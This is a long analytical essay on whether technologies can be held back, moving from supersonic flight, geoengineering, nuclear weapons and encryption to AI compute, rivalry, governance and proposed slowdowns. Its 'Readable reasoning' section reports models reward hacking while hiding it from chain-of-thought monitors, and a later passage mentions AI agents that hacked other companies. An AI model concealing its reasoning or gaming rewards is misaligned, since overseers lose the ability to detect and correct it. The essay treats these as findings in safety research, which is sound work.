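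The ban on overland flight was a stronger restraint than the cancellation, because it also applied to companies willing to spend their own money. It has lasted 53 years and closed routes, such as New York to Los Angeles, that might have made a supersonic airliner profitable. It may soon end, since the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise limit in July 2026 (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States*, 2026). In November the American company Boom Supersonic tested the core of an engine for a new airliner (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026), though the head of United Airlines expects the aircraft to miss its 2029 target. The campaign of the 1960s may therefore have only delayed these flights, but it also affected the design. The proposed rule would allow only aircraft with relatively quiet booms, whereas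 the booms from Boeing's aircraft would have been louder than those over Oklahoma City.

### Solar geoengineering

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a year or two by putting particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. Since 1974 scientists have suggested doing the same with aircraft. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would have direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and would prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in climate damage by mid-century.

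Opponents of solar geoengineering first discouraged publication, and until 2006 an informal taboo kept the subject to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an essay arguing for research, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Most climate scientists still opposed outdoor experiments, so governments rarely paid for them, and environmental groups campaigned against the few that scientists proposed.

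AI Impacts counts two attempts to test solar geoengineering outdoors between 2010 and early 2023, and neither test took place. In 2011 a British team planned to spray water from a kilometre-long hose held up by a balloon, but cancelled the test after protests and a dispute over a patent. In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected, and the project's own advisory committee recommended against the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

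This restraint has weakened. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking permission, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund several small outdoor experiments in cooling the climate.

It is much less certain than the estimates suggest that geoengineering would have brought a net benefit. The estimates assume that its risks, such as changed rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, are small compared with those of climate change, an assumption the experiments were partly meant to test. The benefits would also be spread across the world, and AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country acting alone at only about $10 billion a year. The worst climate damage lies decades ahead, so governments have had little reason to hurry. Opponents clearly stopped research that some scientists wanted to do, but it is harder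 to show that they stopped any government from using geoengineering.

### Two attempts that failed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December a United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

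Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to stop while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge. Later efforts to prevent proliferation were more successful with other countries. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned.

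In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so exported products were generally limited to keys of 40 bits (binary digits). A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, or about a trillion, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days using about 120 computers while they were otherwise idle. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home would have taken $2^{88}$ times as long.

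The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while officials kept a copy of each key. Few people bought it. Free encryption software had already spread abroad, and its supporters exported later versions as printed books, which the rules did not cover. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. The controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption by a few years at most, but they affected software design for longer. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

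### Whether restraint explains the outcomes

Poor performance could explain some of these cases, including the American supersonic airliner and cloning until 2013, but not all of them. Challenge trials were an established method, and Germany's nuclear plants were running reliably when the government decided in 2011 to close them. AI Impacts' companion study of nuclear power (2023) cites an estimate that closing half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and led to 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution.

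A technology can also perform poorly because it was restricted. Korzekwa notes that builders learn less when they build less, so a restricted technology stays expensive and unproven. Geoengineering is the clearest example, because governments say they need evidence that it is safe, and its opponents prevent the experiments that would provide that evidence. Maas adds that once a project has ended, people tend to assume it could never have worked. But restriction could be blamed for any technology's failure, so the claim needs evidence from the particular case. Concorde's losses are good evidence that supersonic airliners had a real economic problem.

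Another objection is that these cases show delay rather than prevention. The overland ban may be about to end, and one essay ended the taboo on geoengineering research. No case can prove that restraint is permanent, since someone may always reverse it. But challenge trials lost most of their value once ordinary trials had succeeded, so delaying them had much the same effect as preventing them. Restraint can also apply to one use of a technology and not another. After Americans learned that their military had seeded clouds over Vietnam to cause rain, the government cut its spending on the technology from about $100 million a year to barely $1 million by 2000. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* reports that small-scale cloud seeding against drought continued.

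A harder objection to answer is that restraint is easy when there is a substitute. Airlines had the 747, stem-cell researchers had skin cells, and Germany had coal and gas. In both failed attempts, the people who wanted the technology saw nothing that could replace it. Some governments that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had a different kind of substitute. South Korea, for example, relied on American protection. South Africa is a partial exception, because it dismantled six finished bombs around 1990 without such protection, though the threats it had built them against were fading. Geoengineering fits the objection least well, because cutting emissions takes decades to slow warming and nobody knows another way to cool the planet within a year or two.

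### Conditions that recur

| Technology | Who could block it | Cost of holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned babies | National regulators | Small | No known attempt by 2020, seven years after the first cloned human embryos |
| Supersonic flight over the United States | Congress and the FAA | Probably small | Banned for 53 years so far |
| Outdoor geoengineering tests | Funders and advisory committees | Unknown | Rare, but increasing since 2022 |
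| Covid challenge trials | Ethics boards | Small for companies, possibly large for the public | Too late to speed up the first vaccines |
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | No body that both sides accepted | Very large, in the eyes of both governments | Arms race |
| Strong encryption abroad | US export officials | Large for software companies | Controls mostly gone by 2000 |

Restraint held where an organization could refuse money or permission and would not profit from granting it. Both failed attempts at restraint lacked some part of this arrangement. Inspectors could have monitored the uranium and huge factories that atomic weapons required, but the two sides would not accept the same inspectors. The US government had clear authority over its own exporters, but anyone with a computer could copy the software.

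In the cases where restraint succeeded, those who held back also gave up little private gain. The public might have benefited greatly from earlier vaccines or a cooler climate, but no single company or country would have captured most of the benefit. Maas adds two conditions that fit the supersonic airliner well: a long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and a single institution in charge.

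Public fear is a less reliable guide to which technologies will be held back. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite disasters and scandals from decades ago, but is unsure whether these events caused the opposition or only made it easier to argue. The Baruch Plan failed despite public fear after Hiroshima. In the early 1970s, test-tube babies alarmed many scientists and theologians, and many of their objections resembled the later case against cloning. The first test-tube baby was born in England in 1978, and millions have followed, because many couples wanted children and had no other way to have them.

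Neither survey can show how often restraint succeeds, because both were searches for successes. Like the early lists of multiple inventions, they give no total to compare their cases with. Maas argues that the true number of successes is higher than the record suggests, since a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. But failed attempts at restraint are also easy to forget once a technology is widely used. A fairer test would start with every technology that a sizeable group was trying to stop in, say, 1970, and follow each case to the present.

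## How contingent the development of AI has been so far

AI has been a large industry for only about fifteen years, so it is too early to know which of its first choices will last. But the five questions already seem to have different answers. There is fairly good evidence that somebody would have built large language models by the mid-2020s, but much less evidence that those models had to take their present form.

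### Computing power and the date of GPT-4

*Large language models* are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train them first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Barnett and colleagues argue that these models arrived almost as soon as computers could support them. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

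A rough calculation supports the date. The number of chips needed to train a model is

$N = \frac{C}{s \, u \, t}$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $s$ is a chip's top speed, $u$ is the share of that speed it reaches in practice and $t$ is the training time. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Nvidia's A100 chip, launched in May 2020, can perform $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ a second. At 35% of that speed for 90 days, the job takes about 24,000 chips, or roughly $240 million at $10,000 each. With the best chip of 2017 it would have taken about 59,000. At the same price, that is about a fifth of what Nvidia then sold to data centres in a year. A very determined buyer could have started before 2020, but it would have been an extraordinary bet.

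The short delay is partly a result of choosing GPT-4 as the example. A company that trains with nearly as much computing power as it can afford will always produce its model soon after that much becomes affordable. GPT-2, a much smaller model that OpenAI announced in 2019, is a better test. Training it took around $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee, which opened in 2012 with 18,688 graphics chips, could in principle have done that many in about three days at a tenth of its top speed. So the computing power existed seven years before the model. But in 2012 nobody had the *transformer*, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and nobody had a good reason to use a national laboratory's machine to predict text. Computing power set the earliest possible date for these models, and ideas and money determined how much later they appeared.

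Releasing a chatbot to the public was a separate decision from building one. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google followed with its own chatbot four months later. Chatbots would have existed without OpenAI, but their public release and the investment that followed might have come later.

### How quickly rivals caught up

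In most of the best-known cases, rivals have matched an AI company's work in a year or less. If that work had been indispensable, matching it should have taken them much longer.

| Leading model | Rival | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | 12 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), July 2024 | 16 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), January 2025 | 4 |
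| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), September 2026 | Under 1 |

The last row compares announcement dates, not test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced Google's model on September 30. Companies can also time their announcements in response to each other. In a broader comparison in January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

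Short gaps between companies suggest that losing any one leading company would now delay progress by months rather than decades. They are weaker evidence that the companies would have made the same discoveries separately, because they learn from one another. Google published the transformer, and other companies used it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called *distillation*, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using. Just knowing that an approach works greatly helps followers decide where to spend their money.

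The gap between two releases can understate how far ahead the first developer was, as OpenAI's o1 shows. It was the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in this approach to mid-2023. DeepSeek was therefore four months behind OpenAI's release but about a year and a half behind its discovery, and by the time it published R1 it had seen that the approach worked. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken alone. Astra and Argon are better evidence that the leaders could replace each other, because training such a model takes months and Google must have started before Astra came out. But both companies were building on the same earlier discoveries, so they may have been no more independent than some of the rival inventors in the American patent records.

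### Graphics chips and the hardware lottery

Barnett and colleagues take the chips for granted, but Nvidia originally designed its graphics chips for video games. A game has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can calculate each one separately. Neural networks need similar arithmetic. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers produces a million results, none of which depends on another. An ordinary processor calculates a few of them at a time, while a graphics chip calculates hundreds or thousands. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming cards in under a week. It won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

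*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases like this as a lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software and "not because the idea is superior". An idea may look like a failure when it only lacks suitable hardware. This had once happened to neural networks. Researchers had known the main training method since the 1980s, but the computers of the time were too slow to show what it could do.

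Without video games, neural networks would probably have succeeded later. Scientists had other uses for chips that do many calculations at once. Google was also running its own AI chips by 2015, but it built them after AlexNet had shown that they would be worth the expense. The popularity of games therefore seems to have affected when AI arrived more than whether it would.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also adapt to the hardware or persuade manufacturers to change it. Both happened with the transformer. The *recurrent* networks that preceded it read text one word at a time, so a passage of 1,000 words took 1,000 consecutive steps, and most of a graphics chip sat idle. A transformer processes all the words at once during training, and its designers presented this speed as one of its main advantages. In 2022 Nvidia added features to its new chips to speed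 up transformers. This mutual adaptation is an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such chips could lead the industry to neglect designs that might be better in the long run. Its example is *text diffusion*, in which a model starts with a passage of blanks or noise and refines all of it together instead of writing from left to right. This is an argument about incentives, so it doesn't show that text diffusion would have won on more suitable chips.

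### Whether other designs reach similar results

Researchers have tested some of the transformer's rivals at moderate size. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, revives the recurrent approach in a form that runs well on graphics chips. A transformer compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, so doubling the length only doubles the work.

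In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained a Mamba model and a transformer on the same data, each with 8 billion adjustable numbers. Mamba matched the transformer on many tasks but was worse at retrieving exact details from earlier in a text, as one would expect from a model that keeps only a summary of what it has read. A hybrid that made the transformer's word-by-word comparisons in only about 7% of its layers did best, scoring 2.65 points higher than the pure transformer on average across 12 standard tests. In 2025 a Chinese team reported that LLaDA, a text-diffusion model of similar size, performed about as well as a comparable transformer from Meta.

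If several designs reach similar results, the arrival of capable language models did not depend on the transformer in particular. Its dominance looks more contingent, just as chance mattered most in the music experiment for songs of middling appeal. But these rivals were far smaller than the leading models, and a design that does well at 8 billion parameters may do worse at a hundred times the size. A company would have to spend a great deal to find out, while its competitors would learn much of the answer for free, a problem the builders of nuclear reactors also faced.

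### Readable reasoning

Equally capable AI designs can differ in how easily people can supervise them. Leading models now write out their reasoning, mostly in ordinary language, before they answer a hard question. Developers can search this *chain of thought* for signs that a model is about to cheat or do harm.

Models write out their reasoning partly because they need to for problems with many steps. A transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it. A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 steps in sequence before it produces a *token*, a word or part of one. It can then read the token back and continue, so a problem that needs 10,000 steps in sequence will take at least 100 tokens of written reasoning. The architecture doesn't require these tokens to make sense to people, but they usually do because the model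 first learned from human writing.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from several rival companies, warned that this readability may be "contingent on the way frontier models are trained today". It described four ways to lose it. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the wording drift from normal English. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself may teach a model to leave things out. Training the final answers to please people may have a similar effect, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers. Finally, a new architecture may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

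Google produced an example of the second by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts to a high score) also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

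If there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the 26% rise applies to their number, unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those mentioned in the written reasoning fell from 888 to about 801. Someone who relied on that reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the total got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, and Google did not use it to make any product, but it shows that a small change can be enough to hide more of the hacking.

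OpenAI's Astra may be an example of the fourth. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that the model uses *recurrent depth*, in which information passes through some of the layers more than once. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this gets more out of a smaller and cheaper model, but also lets the model do more computation before it writes. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the example above, doubling the depth would halve the minimum written reasoning from 100 tokens to 50, so a model would still have to write a good deal.

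Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was one of Korbak's co-authors. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reports that several safety researchers said they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. That worry is reasonable, because a company that limits its models' depth gives up a cost saving that its competitors can take.

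Readable reasoning may also decline without any such decision. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models did better without writing if their initial training had given them a lower *perplexity*, defined as

$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$

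where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the aim of initial training, so progress itself reduces the need to write. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches the same conclusion from a wider collection of evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

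The speed of this decline still depends on how companies train their models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. Yet Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and that even the weaker Gemini models have more than OpenAI's, which capability alone would not explain.

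Some of the damage may also be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. Nobody has shown that it works on a leading model, or that it would keep working as perplexity falls.

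### Who controls the models and how people use them

A model's *weights* are the numbers set by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run and modify the model, whereas a company that keeps them secret can charge for access and cut off users. The technology allows either approach, and some companies have switched between them. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, then published it. It sold access to GPT-3 and GPT-4 without releasing their weights, but released two open-weight models in August 2025. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating online within about a week. That summer, Meta released a successor and permitted most commercial uses. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 with almost no restrictions. Once people have copied a model's weights, the company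 cannot recall them, though it can stop releasing new ones.

Training was so expensive that a few rich companies or governments were likely to lead, but it was less certain which ones. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within five days. If it had refused, Microsoft might have gained much of OpenAI's staff and knowledge. Anthropic and Google soon matched GPT-4, so this would probably have changed who controlled the leading models more than what the models could do.

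Barnett and colleagues expect systems that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them. They argue that a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer could build a thousand cleaning robots. So far, companies sell the same models for both purposes. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model for filling in forms, drafting summaries and testing software, and a customer can check every step of such work or delegate all of it. The argument for replacement is strongest where a machine can do the whole job and buyers care only about the result. It is weaker for teaching, medicine or law, where customers may prefer a person and governments can require one.

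## What the historical evidence implies for steering advanced AI

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the company Mechanize to automate the whole economy, make a narrower claim than their essay's title suggests. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". In their view, governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, but not give it up altogether.

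A country can more easily forgo a technology that has a substitute. A country without nuclear power can heat its homes with gas, so Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear power a poor test of human control over technology. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite international opposition. They discount human cloning because a cloned child would bring no competitive advantage for decades. AI could bring an advantage much sooner and in every industry, since a machine can in principle do any task, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

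Past efforts to restrain technologies have had mixed results. Catholic monarchies failed to contain Protestantism by licensing printers, but the first Ottoman press for Turkish books in Arabic script opened only in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's. Historians disagree about whether prohibition or weak demand caused that delay. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than have considered building them. Restraint did not stop these technologies from being developed, but it may have affected who got them and when.

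### How competition selects technologies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for such determinism, *military–economic adaptationism*. Societies may choose technologies for many reasons, but societies that choose less effective technologies tend to lose wars, trade or influence, and others copy the winners. Eventually most societies use whatever helps them compete, even if few people wanted it. Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Researchers see people arguing over designs when they study a single factory, but mostly the results of competition when they compare continents over centuries.

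Japan's rulers, for example, restricted gun-making after the country's civil wars ended in the early 1600s, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began to buy and build modern weapons.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tested the idea with two centuries of data on how quickly countries adopted new technologies. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among more states, which the paper attributes to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. But the paper studied the spread of existing technologies, so its results don't show that competition determines what people invent.

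A small competitive disadvantage also takes a long time to have a large effect. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One grows by 3% a year, while the other gives up some technology and grows by 2%. After 20 years the faster one is 22% larger, a gap that a country could tolerate. If the faster one instead grows by 10% a year, it ends up 4.5 times as large. A safety rule that makes AI slightly less profitable could therefore last for decades, while a ban on AI that competitors did not adopt would be much harder to sustain.

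### Replies to the determinists

In the Cosmos Institute essay *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that the determinists have made their claim impossible to disprove. They can say a technology offered a decisive advantage if someone builds it, and that it didn't if nobody does. This is a real danger, but judging the advantage by what people expected at the time avoids it. By that standard, the record mostly supports Barnett and colleagues, since restraint failed for atomic weapons and encryption, where people expected to lose most by holding back. But two cases are too few to establish a general law.

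Drago's main positive example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete with coal. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of total production, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. This is good evidence that early buyers can change which technology is cheapest. But solar panels and coal plants are close substitutes, since both produce electricity, and the change took about half a century.

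Drago hopes AI tools for workers could improve in the same way and remain competitive with systems that replace workers. He thinks the makers of these tools would learn faster because they would have more customers. But he warns the opportunity may not last, because people who lose their jobs can't buy many tools. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, since Mechanize is recruiting engineers to automate work and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building AI to serve individual users.

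Other critics accept much of the determinist view. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, compares AI to the end of the British Empire. Britain was always likely to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and left border disputes that continue today. On this view, highly automated economies may be inevitable but could take different forms, and faster development leaves societies less time to prepare. The comparison shows why governments' choices would still matter if these economies were inevitable, though it can't show how much freedom governments have over AI.

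Maas goes further in *No True Scotland*, which collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways and argues that more paths were workable than people tend to assume. These cases count against the claim that each problem has only one efficient solution, but they are weaker evidence about modern companies, which compete worldwide and learn of each other's products within days.

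### AI compared with earlier cases

Whether the history of restraint applies to AI depends on how closely its conditions match those of earlier technologies.

| Condition | Atomic weapons, 1946 | Supersonic airliners, 1960s | Strong encryption, 1990s | Leading AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | None | Ordinary jets | None for private messages | People and older models for many tasks |
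| Capable actors | The US, with the Soviet Union three years from its first test | Three programmes | Anyone with a computer | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Cost of entry | About $2 billion | Over $1 billion | Almost nothing | Billions to train, far less to run |
| Visibility | Large factories | Very high | Almost none | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| Speed of reward | Immediate once built | Many years, if ever | Immediate | Weeks or months |
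| Standards still unsettled | International inspection | Limits on noise | Key lengths and official access | Testing, monitoring and outside access |

Of the conditions that affect restraint, the speed of reward is the least favourable, because a company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready. The small number of capable actors and the high cost of entry are more favourable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers rather than training, but few organisations could afford even a fraction of it. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

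Computing power is also concentrated in one country. The United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 10% of the total but 18% of the chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls. Government policy has therefore already affected who controls AI, although Chinese companies can still train capable models.

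Data centres of this size are hard to hide, but inspectors who watched only the largest would miss most of the world's AI computing power. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites, three of them in China, were open or under construction in July 2026, and that together they represented about 27% of deployed AI computing power. A building's size and power supply also reveal little about whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors of a uranium plant have an easier task, since enriched uranium has few uses.

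A company that has to wait for next year's AI model can keep using this year's, so it loses only the difference between them. Postponing one generation of models is therefore a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI, and most of the proposals made in 2026 are closer to postponement.

### The cost of training and the cost of running

The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems on two mathematics tests fell by factors of 3.23 and 24.5 a year. At those rates, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $310 or $41 in a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

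People can run such models cheaply at home, even if they could not train one themselves, because someone else has paid for the training and published the weights. If companies kept the weights secret, home users would have nothing to run, however cheap their hardware became. Decisions about publishing and protecting weights therefore have a large effect on who controls AI. Once copies of a model are circulating, regulating it becomes as difficult as regulating encryption software.

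Training costs for a fixed level of ability fall too, as methods and chips improve. If training costs $C$ today and falls by a factor of $f$ each year, an organisation with a budget of $B$ can afford it after

$T = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln f}$

years. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and a smaller organisation can spend $50 million. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, the smaller organisation has to wait 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 10, the wait is only two years. These rates are illustrations, and the running prices above don't measure them. But on any such rate, high costs limit the number of capable actors only for a time, unless each new generation is so much better that older abilities no longer matter.

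### How long one actor's delay would last

The effect of one company's delay depends on how far ahead it is. If the leader waits for a period $d$ and its nearest rival is $g$ behind and keeps going, the next advance arrives late by

$D = \min(d, g)$

because the rival makes it after $g$ if the leader has not already done so. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports. Epoch AI's January estimate put Chinese models seven months behind on average. The table uses three months for the gap between American companies.

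| Who waits for a year | Nearest rival still working | Delay to the next advance |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | Another American company | 3 months |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | 7 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | None assumed | 12 months |

The true delays could be longer. Followers copy much of what leaders publish and sell, so a leader that stopped publishing and selling would slow them down. Chinese companies also have much less computing power, which could make it harder to pass the American models than to catch up with them. But staff and investors might leave a company that waited and help its rivals move faster.

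The table does not show that competition defeats every attempt to hold back. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January, and paused general releases of new leading models until it had better safeguards against misuse. OpenAI paused training in July after its agents hacked other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But these pauses lasted weeks or months, and no leading company has tested whether it could wait for years.

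### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They feared that automated research might speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

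Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. It could instead be a problem of trust, in which each would go slowly if it were confident enough that the others would too. Suppose two companies each value going slowly together at 3, racing together at 2 and going slowly alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both will race unless someone forces them to stop. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because an uncontrolled AI would endanger its makers too, each would rather go slowly when it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Inspection could be enough to solve the trust problem, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties.

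Public statements suggest that at least some leaders see the problem as one of trust. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. But it is easy to support a slowdown that nobody can enforce, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws by early December.

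### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with other governments, including China's. The evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, and Amodei described them as the key to verifying any agreement. They could provide the confidence that the companies in the numerical example lack.

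The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into an outline for legislation. It calls for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider powers to pace development. It would let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

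The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to help improve later ones. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects.

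| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that postponing initial training by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the waiting periods also assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. A company could avoid a rule that covered only large improvements by making many small ones.

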